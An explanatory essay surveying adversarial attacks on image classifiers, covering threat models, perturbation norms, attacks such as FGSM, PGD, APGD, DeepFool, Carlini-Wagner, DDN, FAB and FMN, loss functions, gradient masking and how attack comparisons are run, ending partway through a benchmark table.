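# Adversarial attacks that share a threat model: why there are so many and how to choose among them

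## The problem that all these attacks try to solve

In machine learning, an adversarial attack is an algorithm that makes a small change to an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which use the pixel values of a picture to compute a score for each possible label and return the label with the highest score. If someone changes the pixels of a cat photograph in the right pattern, by amounts too small for a person to notice, the classifier may return "truck".

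*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits two groups with starting the field. Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could fool trained support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks, and framed the attack as a minimisation problem. Christian Szegedy's group independently found the same fragility in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example". Both groups published in 2013, and researchers have since published dozens of attack algorithms. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 20 of them in 102 implementations. Nearly all of these algorithms solve the same small optimisation problem or a close variant.

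### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A comparison between two attacks means little unless they share a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. A targeted attack is harder because only the chosen label counts as a success. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so some untargeted attacks search by targeting one wrong label after another.

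Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A query-based attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or just the label. A transfer attacker may have no access to the target, and computes adversarial examples on another model, called the surrogate, in the hope that they also fool the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse does not hold.

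Describing the attacker's capability mathematically requires a definition of "small". The usual one is a norm, which turns a whole pattern of changes into a single number. The four common norms can give very different sizes for the same change. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures, has 3,072 values (three per pixel), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table compares a faint change to all of these values with a drastic change to just one.

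| Norm | What it measures | Every value moves by 8/255 | One value goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the sizes of the changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of their squares | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

A limit on the ℓ0 norm therefore lets the attacker change only a few values, but by any amount. A limit on ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every value, but only slightly. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms fall between these. ℓ1 limits the total change, while ℓ2, ordinary straight-line distance, penalises large individual changes more heavily and so tends to favour spreading the change across many values. The limit is called the perturbation bound and written ε. For ℓ∞, the usual example is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound allows each value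 to move up or down by at most eight steps.

The norm and the bound together determine what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defence's designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, an adversarial example with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.1 may be worth publishing but does not refute their claim. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 5.5. Carlini and colleagues also concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly, since few real attackers care about ℓ∞ distance, but they defend the convention because a model that fails under these simplified conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

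### Two ways to write the problem

Let x be the original input with its d values, y its true label, δ the change, and f(x) the label that the classifier returns. Let L be a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the true label. A fixed-bound attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

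A minimum-norm attack has no preset bound and looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The last condition in each line keeps the result a valid image. The loss in the first version is a proxy for the attacker's goal, a wrong label. The attacker can use the loss to choose which direction to move because it changes gradually, whereas the label stays constant until it flips.

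An exact solution to the second problem would also solve the first at every ε. Suppose the smallest successful ℓ∞ change for some image is 0.02. Then an attack can succeed at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) but not at 4/255 (about 0.016). Solving the second problem with a fixed-bound attack takes more work, because the attack must be run at several values of ε to narrow down the point where it starts to succeed. Both problems concern the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong.

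### Success rate and robust accuracy

Researchers run an attack on a set of test images and report either the attack success rate, which is the share of images for which the attack causes an error while staying within ε, or robust accuracy, which is the share that the classifier still gets right.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% only if the success rate is calculated over all inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right without any attack, and an attack then breaks 450 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 45%. Cinà and colleagues define the success rate over all inputs, so the 100 images the classifier already got wrong count as successes with a change of zero, and the success rate is 55%. Other papers count only the images the classifier originally got right, which gives a success rate of 50%. Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies.

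Both figures also depend on ε. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that an attack can do well at one bound and poorly at another. The remedy is a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve from one run, because it records the size of the smallest perturbation it finds for each image.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

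Anyone can check a successful attack by running the model on the changed image, reading off the label and measuring the norm, but a failed attack leaves nothing to check. The organisers of the yearly contest for neural-network verifiers (programs that try to prove that no adversarial example exists) built this asymmetry into their rules. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that if two programs disagree about an image, the one that claims a violation must support its claim, which the organisers accept if and only if it comes with a valid counterexample.

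Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature* that when an attack fails to fool a model, a different attack might have succeeded. The robust accuracy measured with one attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model gets right at every point within ε.

A few thousand test images are enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but random sampling can easily miss the worst case around an image because it can be extremely rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The attacker therefore has to search, and the search can get stuck because a neural network's loss is not a concave function of its input. The loss has many separate peaks, and a method that follows the gradient uphill stops at whichever peak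 it reaches.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental finding about particular networks, and they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

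Some models also have misleading gradients. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples, so the attack fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. Attacks seem to fail often, whether from masking or other causes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked more than 50 published models with a new combination of attacks and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one, often by more than 10%.

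In principle, one can compute the true answer for networks built from ReLUs, which are units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, and once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function that standard solvers can handle. But the number of patterns can reach 2ⁿ for n units, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that the paper discusses have 300 units each, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. The researchers could verify properties of those networks only because solvers can skip most of the patterns. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that avoids very rapid growth in running time in every case.

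Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but the gap is still wide. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of vision transformers, now a common type of image network. The proposers cut the models down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and set ε to 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound. They then kept only the images on which a strong attack had failed and which a basic verifier could not settle easily. The contest does include one far larger network, with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. Ladner and colleagues still call verification "an open problem" in 2026, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes hard cases as often infeasible within a reasonable amount of computation.

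There is a cheaper kind of proof, which gives a bound from the other side. If a known constant L (here a Lipschitz constant, not the loss) limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes, then the lead of the winning score over the runner-up guarantees a safe distance. For the ℓ2 norm that distance is the lead divided by √2·L. The share of images that are correct and whose safe distance is at least ε is the certified robust accuracy, and the true figure must lie between the two:

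certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any attack

However, Brau and colleagues explain that the easy estimate of L for an ordinary network is far too pessimistic, so the guaranteed distance is tiny. The certificate becomes useful when the designers build and train the network for it. For other large networks, researchers mostly have only the upper bound, and a weak attack makes a weak defence look good. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise the standard way of ranking defences for the same reason, since researchers cannot tell from a high robust accuracy alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is poor.

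### Combining attacks image by image

Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a researcher can run several and keep the lowest. They can choose the best single attack for the whole dataset or the best attack for each image, and the two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a classifier gets ten unmodified images right. Attack A breaks images 1 to 5 and attack B breaks images 4 to 8, so each has a success rate of 50%, and either one alone shows only that robust accuracy is at most 50%. But an attacker who has both will use whichever works on each image, and together they break images 1 to 8. The success rate is then 80%, so robust accuracy is at most 20%.

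The per-input worst case counts an image as broken if any attack in the set breaks it, and only then averages over images. Goodfellow calls this procedure attack bundling. He also shows how much reporting only the best single attack can understate the success rate. If there are n images and n attacks, and each attack breaks exactly one image that no other attack breaks, the best single attack scores 1/n and the bundle scores 100%. For minimum-norm attacks, the equivalent is to keep the smallest distance that any attack found for each image.

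Bundling assumes that the attacker can try every attack before committing to one. A white-box attacker can do this on its own copy of the model. A transfer attacker with one attempt against an unknown target cannot, and neither can an attacker with a perfect copy but only moments to act, so the bundled figure may overstate the danger from these attackers. It is still the tightest upper bound on the model's robustness that the bundled attacks can provide.

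It also complicates any ranking of the attacks. Suppose a third attack, C, breaks only images 9 and 10. Its success rate is 20%, by far the lowest of the three, but without it nobody would have learned that the model's true robust accuracy on these ten images is zero. A researcher who had already run A would gain three images by adding B and two by adding C, while one who had run both A and B would gain the last two by adding C. If all attacks bound the same number, which should a researcher run, and how can we tell whether one is better than another?

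## How the algorithms differ and why new ones keep appearing

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the best attack, so there is no need to choose among algorithms. Suppose a classifier multiplies three inputs by the weights (3, −1, 2), adds up the results and a constant, and returns the first label if the total is positive and the second if it is negative. If the total for some input, called the margin, is 1.2, the attacker has to lower it to just below zero to flip the label.

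Under the ℓ∞ norm the attacker should move every input by the full ε, lowering the first and third and raising the second, whose weight is negative. The total falls by 3ε + ε + 2ε = 6ε, so the smallest sufficient ε is 1.2/6 = 0.2. The gradient of the total is the list of weights, so an attacker who knows the gradient can find this change in one step using only the signs. Under ℓ2 the smallest sufficient change is proportional to the weights, and its length is 1.2/√14 ≈ 0.32. Under ℓ1 the attacker should move only the input with the largest weight.

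| Norm | Best change | Its size in that norm |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.26, +0.09, −0.17) | 0.32 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

Each of these changes is larger than necessary under the other two norms. The ℓ∞ solution, for example, has an ℓ2 size of 0.35. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the general rule that the smallest ℓp change is the margin divided by the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

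Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes have such large effects. An attacker who changes each of n inputs by ε can shift the total by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the shift is 0.96 when ε = 8/255 and the average weight is 0.01. They also trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One signed step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear model, no other change within the bound does more damage.

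A ReLU network is linear only within small regions, and its slope changes from one to the next, so the gradient at x can be wrong a short distance away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and the result of one signed step lie in different regions, with more non-linearity between them than in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from an image to an adversarial example and found that the target label's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true, because the score's slope can change slightly many times while the overall rise stays close to linear. Treating a real network as linear is only partly effective for an attacker, and much of the difference between published attacks lies in how they deal with the non-linearity.

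### Attacks with a fixed bound

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear and takes the one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Szegedy's group generated adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to train on adversarial examples, so they developed the fast gradient sign method, which needs one forward and one backward pass.

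The price is accuracy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM against Inception v3, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Even the smallest bound they tried, 2/255, halved the network's accuracy. Raising the bound to 32/255 then made hardly any difference, which is not how a linear model would behave. Their remedy, the basic iterative method (BIM, also called I-FGSM), takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

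xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and clipping replaces any value outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value. In the original experiments, each value moved by 1/255 per step, and the attack ran for ten steps when ε = 8/255. BIM produced better adversarial images than FGSM when ε was below 48/255.

BIM always starts from the original image, so it climbs to the same peak of the loss every time. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, starts from a random point within the bound instead, and the attacker can repeat it from several:

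x₀ = x + random noise within the bound
xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Π stands for projection, which returns the nearest allowed point. For ℓ∞, this is the same clipping as before. PGD is BIM with a random start. It was the attack behind the conjecture that other gradient methods would not find much higher peaks in the loss. If that conjecture had settled the question, there would have been little reason to publish another white-box attack of this kind after 2017.

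One reason to continue was transfer. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it trusts one gradient too far, while BIM "overfits" it by running greedily into a poor local peak that other models do not share. They computed adversarial images on Inception v3 and tried them on a related network, Inception v4. FGSM fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the other network 28.2% of the time. BIM fooled the surrogate every time, but the other network only 22.8% of the time. Their own method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients, known as momentum, and steps along its sign:

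gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm before adding it to a running sum of gradients, because gradients vary greatly in size between steps and one large gradient could otherwise dominate the sum. When the decay factor μ is 0, the method is the same as BIM. MI-FGSM fooled the surrogate every time and Inception v4 48.8% of the time.

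PGD also had a practical fault, which was that somebody had to choose α. Croce and Hein show that the result depends heavily on this choice. They add that PGD takes the same steps whether it has 25 iterations or 1,000, and carries on in the same way whether or not the loss is rising. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step η of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and shortens it when progress stalls. For ℓ∞ an update looks like this:

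z = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))
xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The last term is momentum. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves η if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it left η unchanged at the last check and has not improved on its best loss since. After halving η, it restarts from the best point it has found. APGD explores the allowed region during the long early stretches between checks and refines its best candidate during the short later ones. The user sets only the number of iterations.

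On networks that Mądry's group had trained, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with any of the seven fixed step sizes that Croce and Hein tried, but the effect on robust accuracy was small. Averaged over 43 models, the most dependable fixed-step version left 54.84% of images correctly classified and APGD left 54.00%. When Croce and Hein kept the fixed step and changed only the loss, the figure fell to 50.42%. So the conjecture held up fairly well for the peaks of one particular loss, but changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than switching to APGD did.

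### Three losses and what happens when one goes flat

A classifier's raw scores for the labels are called logits and written zᵢ. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Most of the attacks above use cross-entropy, the loss that developers normally use to train classifiers:

cross-entropy = −log pᵧ = −zᵧ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

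The margin loss skips the probabilities and compares the true label's logit with the best of the others:

margin loss = maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − zᵧ

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so it tracks the attacker's goal directly. The third loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), divides this by the gap between the largest logit z₍₁₎ and the third largest z₍₃₎:

DLR = −(zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

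Suppose that a classifier has two labels and the true label's logit exceeds the other's by a margin of 20. The probability of the wrong label is then 1/(1 + e²⁰), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin has this same size, while the slope of the margin loss has size 1 at every margin.

A signed step ignores the size of the gradient, so a slope of 2 × 10⁻⁹ would be harmless if there were no rounding. The cross-entropy gradient is the sum of (pᵧ − 1) times the gradient of the true logit and p_wrong times the gradient of the wrong one. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds pᵧ to exactly 1 and the first term becomes zero. The second term can survive because 32-bit numbers are much more finely spaced near zero. Each step is then chosen only to raise the wrong logit, and no longer to lower the true one. At a margin of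 about 100, the second term also becomes zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image stops changing and the classifier appears robust.

A published CIFAR-10 defence appeared robust to PGD because of the scale of its logits. Croce and Hein found that nearly all entries of its cross-entropy gradient were exactly zero, which made PGD ineffective. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which preserves their order and so cannot change any label. This restored the gradients, and PGD broke many more images.

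Carlini and Wagner had run into the same problem in 2016, when they compared seven losses in one targeted attack on handwritten digits. Two of the seven have the same formula, a margin cut off at zero, but one applies it to probabilities and the other to logits. With randomly chosen target labels, the probability version succeeded on 44% of the images and the logit version on all of them. Cross-entropy also succeeded on all of them but needed larger changes, with an average ℓ2 size of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit version.

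The ratio loss removes the effect of the logits' scale altogether. The table shows the same three logits multiplied by 10 and by 100, with the first label as the true one.

| Logits | Total probability of the wrong labels | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.33 | −1 | −0.5 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −10 | −0.5 |
| (200, 100, 0) | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | −100 | −0.5 |

Multiplying all the logits by the same factor does not change the ratio, because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to all of them has no effect either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, it would equal the numerator for every correctly classified image, and the loss would always be −1. DLR therefore needs at least three labels and cannot replace the margin loss in a two-label problem.

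Whether DLR improves much on the margin loss is less clear. The margin loss changes with the scale of the logits, but its gradient does not vanish, and Croce and Hein say only that extreme rescaling could "in principle" defeat it. Under fixed-step PGD, the two losses gave almost the same average robust accuracy, 50.42% for the margin loss and 50.47% for DLR. Croce and Hein favour DLR because on individual models the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. For ℓ2 attacks, they found only marginal differences among all three losses.

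### Attacks that look for the smallest change

Minimum-norm attacks must make the model give a wrong label, which is a harder constraint to enforce than a fixed bound. A fixed-bound attack can enforce its limit by clipping, but no simple operation moves an image to the nearest point with a wrong label. Szegedy's group replaced the constraint with a penalty, minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen wrong label. They repeated the search with different weights until they found one that worked well.

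DeepFool avoids the weight by going back to the linear formula. Let m(x) be the margin. At each step the attack pretends that m is linear, jumps to where it should reach zero, and starts again from there:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − m(xₜ) · ∇m(xₜ) / ‖∇m(xₜ)‖₂²

When there are more than two labels, DeepFool computes the distance to each rival label's boundary and moves the input toward the nearest one. It stops when the label flips, then lengthens the final change by 2% because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary. On the linear example it finishes in one step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues meant it to be more precise than FGSM and faster than the penalty method. On a small digit classifier, it took 110 milliseconds per image, while the penalty method took over four seconds. They acknowledge that it is greedy and may miss the smallest change.

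Carlini and Wagner accepted a slower search in return for smaller changes. They kept the penalty but put the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. For a target label t they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

where κ sets how confidently the network must choose t. Their analysis of why cross-entropy does badly here is about c, which has to balance the two terms for the whole search. The gradient of the cross-entropy averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times as much. A c large enough to get the search moving is far too large by the end, so the search rushes across the boundary with little regard for the size of the change.

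They also replaced clipping, which can disrupt optimisers that use momentum. They wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searched over w without constraints. The attack takes a lot of computation because it has to find the right c separately for each image. When comparing losses, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image.

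Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best c for handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and also depended on how the model was trained. Their attack, DDN, has no c. It keeps a current radius εₜ, which it shrinks if the image already fools the network and grows otherwise.

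εₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · εₜ if xₜ is misclassified, (1 + γ) · εₜ if not
δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α · ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₂, rescaled to length εₜ₊₁

When the search alternates between one step down and one step up at the boundary, each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05 this factor is 0.9975, so the radius slowly shrinks as it oscillates. Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and reported better results.

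DeepFool had a different fault. Each of its jumps starts from the current point and takes no account of where the original image was, so detours add up. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, therefore project two points onto the linearised boundary at each step, the current one and the original, and take a weighted average:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) · P(xₜ) + a · P(x), with a = dₜ / (dₜ + d₀), up to a fixed maximum

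Here P is the projection, and dₜ and d₀ are the distances of the current point and the original from the linearised boundary. The full version of the attack, called FAB, also overshoots slightly, as DeepFool does. When the current point is close to the boundary, a is small and the attack stays nearby, where the linear approximation is most reliable. Whenever FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there. It has no step size to tune. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect it, because the distance to the boundary is a margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient, and rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. However, each step takes more computation because of the projections.

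Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, went back to DDN because its steps are cheap. Their complaint was that it works only for ℓ2. DDN stretches or shrinks every perturbation to exactly the current radius, which under the sparser norms keeps the attack from exploring. Their FMN attack projects a perturbation only if it lies outside the radius, and can therefore use ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. It uses the margin loss because cross-entropy saturates. Until it has found a first adversarial example, it sets the radius with the linear formula:

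εₜ₊₁ = ‖δₜ‖ₚ + m(xₜ) / ‖∇m(xₜ)‖_q

On the linear example with ℓ∞, this gives the exact answer, 0 + 1.2/6 = 0.2, on the first attempt. After that, the algorithm grows and shrinks the radius as DDN does, but by smaller and smaller amounts so that the search converges.

The ℓ0 norm is hard to use with all gradient methods. It counts changed values, and that count stays the same when a change of 0.3 becomes 0.2, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contributed least. FMN takes a gradient step and keeps only the largest changes. *σ-zero* (Schönherr and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient, and uses an adaptive projection to adjust the balance between lowering the loss and changing fewer values.

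A simple smooth count adds δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) for each value, where σ is small. With σ = 0.001, an unchanged value counts as 0, a change of 0.01 as 0.09 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. Reducing a small change now lowers the total, so gradient descent can push that change to zero.

### Why there are so many

Attacks differ partly because threat models differ. Even in the linear example, the best perturbation depends on the norm, and some techniques do not carry over from one norm to another, as Pintor and colleagues found with DDN. But the four common norms and two forms of the problem make only eight combinations, or sixteen if we separate targeted from untargeted attacks. The variety of threat models is a well-documented reason for having several attacks, but it does not explain why so many share the same threat model. For example, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, DDN, FAB and FMN can all look for the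 smallest ℓ2 change.

Compute budgets explain more of the variety among attacks, and researchers say what they wanted to speed up. FGSM and DDN both came from researchers who wanted to train on adversarial examples, which requires running the attack on every batch of training images. Carlini and Wagner accepted a slower attack to find the smallest change they could. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) argues that an attack should also be judged by its speed, because iterative methods can always find better solutions given more time. Its attack reaches the decision boundary quickly, then spends its remaining steps moving along the boundary to reduce the change.

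Croce and Hein say it is clear that no universally best attack exists, apart from exact methods, because the optimization problem is not convex and the best attack depends on running time, architecture and dataset. This is plausible, but they do not prove it. Even when the problem is not convex, one method could still be best on every network people actually build. The claim rests on experience with attacks that do well on some models and badly on others.

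Much of that experience comes from defences. The clearest example is Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which they designed to test defensive distillation. This defence trains a network on another network's output probabilities, with the logits divided by a constant during training. If the finished network skips that division, its logits are larger by the same factor, and large logits flatten the cross-entropy loss. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time. Similarly, Croce and Hein proposed the DLR loss after showing how the scale of the logits can cause PGD to fail.

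Step rules can fail in the same way. With cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. The exceptions were mostly models with gradient masking, for which a crude fixed step of 2ε worked best. Not every new attack seems to have been a response to a defence, although *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) describes each generation of attacks as designed to overcome the defences before it. DDN and FMN mainly made existing searches faster or more general, and MI-FGSM was largely meant to improve transfer.

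New attacks also keep appearing partly because they are easy to make. Sheatsley and colleagues break well-known attacks into a loss, a rule for weighting the pixels, a norm, an optional random start, an optional change of variables and an optimiser, and count 576 possible combinations. In their scheme, adding the random start turns BIM into PGD, and changing the optimiser turns PGD into APGD with cross-entropy. Dong and colleagues note that replacing the current gradient with the accumulated one gives a momentum version of any iterative attack. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) sets out FGSM, BIM, PGD and two momentum attacks in nearly identical formulas, then adds a new momentum attack.

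It is well documented that attacks consist of interchangeable parts. This explains why new ones are easy to produce, but not why anyone would want more of them. It also means that attacks are less diverse than one would expect from their number. Pintor and colleagues say that most are small variations of one technique and tend to fail together. They cite a defence called Ensemble Diversity, against which projected-gradient attacks all fail in much the same way. A researcher may therefore learn little more from ten such attacks than from one.

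The remaining explanation is that researchers are rewarded for reporting a higher number. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN "significantly outperforms" existing attacks for three of the four norms, Schönherr and colleagues that σ-zero outperforms all competing sparse attacks, and Carlini and Wagner that their attacks are often much more effective than earlier ones and never worse. These claims make the explanation plausible, but researchers who had simply made a better attack would write the same things, and in several of these cases they had repaired a real fault. The explanation is a conjecture about motives, which can't be tested using only papers that propose attacks. A fair test would need to include unpublished attacks, to see whether editors and reviewers reject useful methods that fail to beat the previous best.

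## Comparisons by attack authors and in open contests

Researchers who propose a new attack usually run the comparison with earlier attacks themselves. They choose which earlier attacks to include, which models and perturbation bound to use, which settings to try and when to stop. The other long-established way to rank attacks is a public contest, in which the organisers make some of these choices.

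### Comparisons by the inventors

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that later papers call BB, after Brendel and Bethge. Most attacks start at or near the original image and look for the decision boundary, but BB starts from a distant image that the classifier already labels differently and follows the boundary towards the original. The paper compared BB with PGD and a version of PGD that uses the Adam optimiser for ℓ∞, and with the Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN for ℓ2.

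The tests covered six models, five of them defended, with 1,000 images each. Brendel and colleagues ran every attack five times per image at each of its chosen settings, of which Carlini-Wagner had 96 and SparseFool, a sparse attack, had one. For ℓ∞, they chose ε for each model so that the best attack would leave about half the images correctly classified, which makes differences between attacks easier to see.

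BB won or tied in almost every comparison, but the size of the win depended on the model. On an undefended ImageNet network, PGD left 51.0% of images correctly classified and BB left 37.0%, a difference of 140 images. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, the figures were 57.1% and 57.0%, a difference of one image. Someone who tested only one of these networks would have concluded that BB was either a large advance or no improvement. In the ℓ∞ comparison, PGD used cross-entropy and BB used the margin loss, so some of BB's gain may come from the loss rather than from following the boundary.

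Brendel and colleagues also plotted each attack's result against the number of queries it had made to the model, which shows differences that a single final score would not. PGD led slightly for the first ten or so queries, which BB needs to find a starting point on the boundary, and BB generally led after that. For ℓ2, BB came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred.

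These curves leave out the computation spent on tuning. At every point, Brendel and colleagues used the setting that worked best on that model, and finding it for Carlini-Wagner took up to 480 runs per image (96 settings, five times each). An attacker who doesn't know the best setting in advance has to run that search too. When they cut the search from eight settings and five repetitions to one setting and one repetition, BB, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all did roughly 15% to 19% worse. Using the same setting on every model made Carlini-Wagner a further 16% worse but didn't affect BB.

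Pintor and colleagues studied tuning more directly when they compared FMN with BB, FAB, DDN and Carlini-Wagner. They used 1,000 images on each of seven networks, four for MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and three for CIFAR-10, and gave each attack 1,000 queries. They first tuned the attacks per image, running each one 10 to 16 times with different settings or starting points and keeping the smallest successful change. They then tuned them per dataset, using one setting for all images. The table shows the median ℓ2 size of the changes (smaller is better) on an undefended MNIST network.

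| Attack | Best run for each image | One setting for all images |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 1.41 (1st) | 1.61 (3rd) |
| BB | 1.43 (2nd) | 1.75 (5th) |
| FAB | 1.45 (3rd) | 1.54 (2nd) |
| DDN | 1.46 (4th) | 1.47 (1st) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.49 (5th) | 1.63 (4th) |

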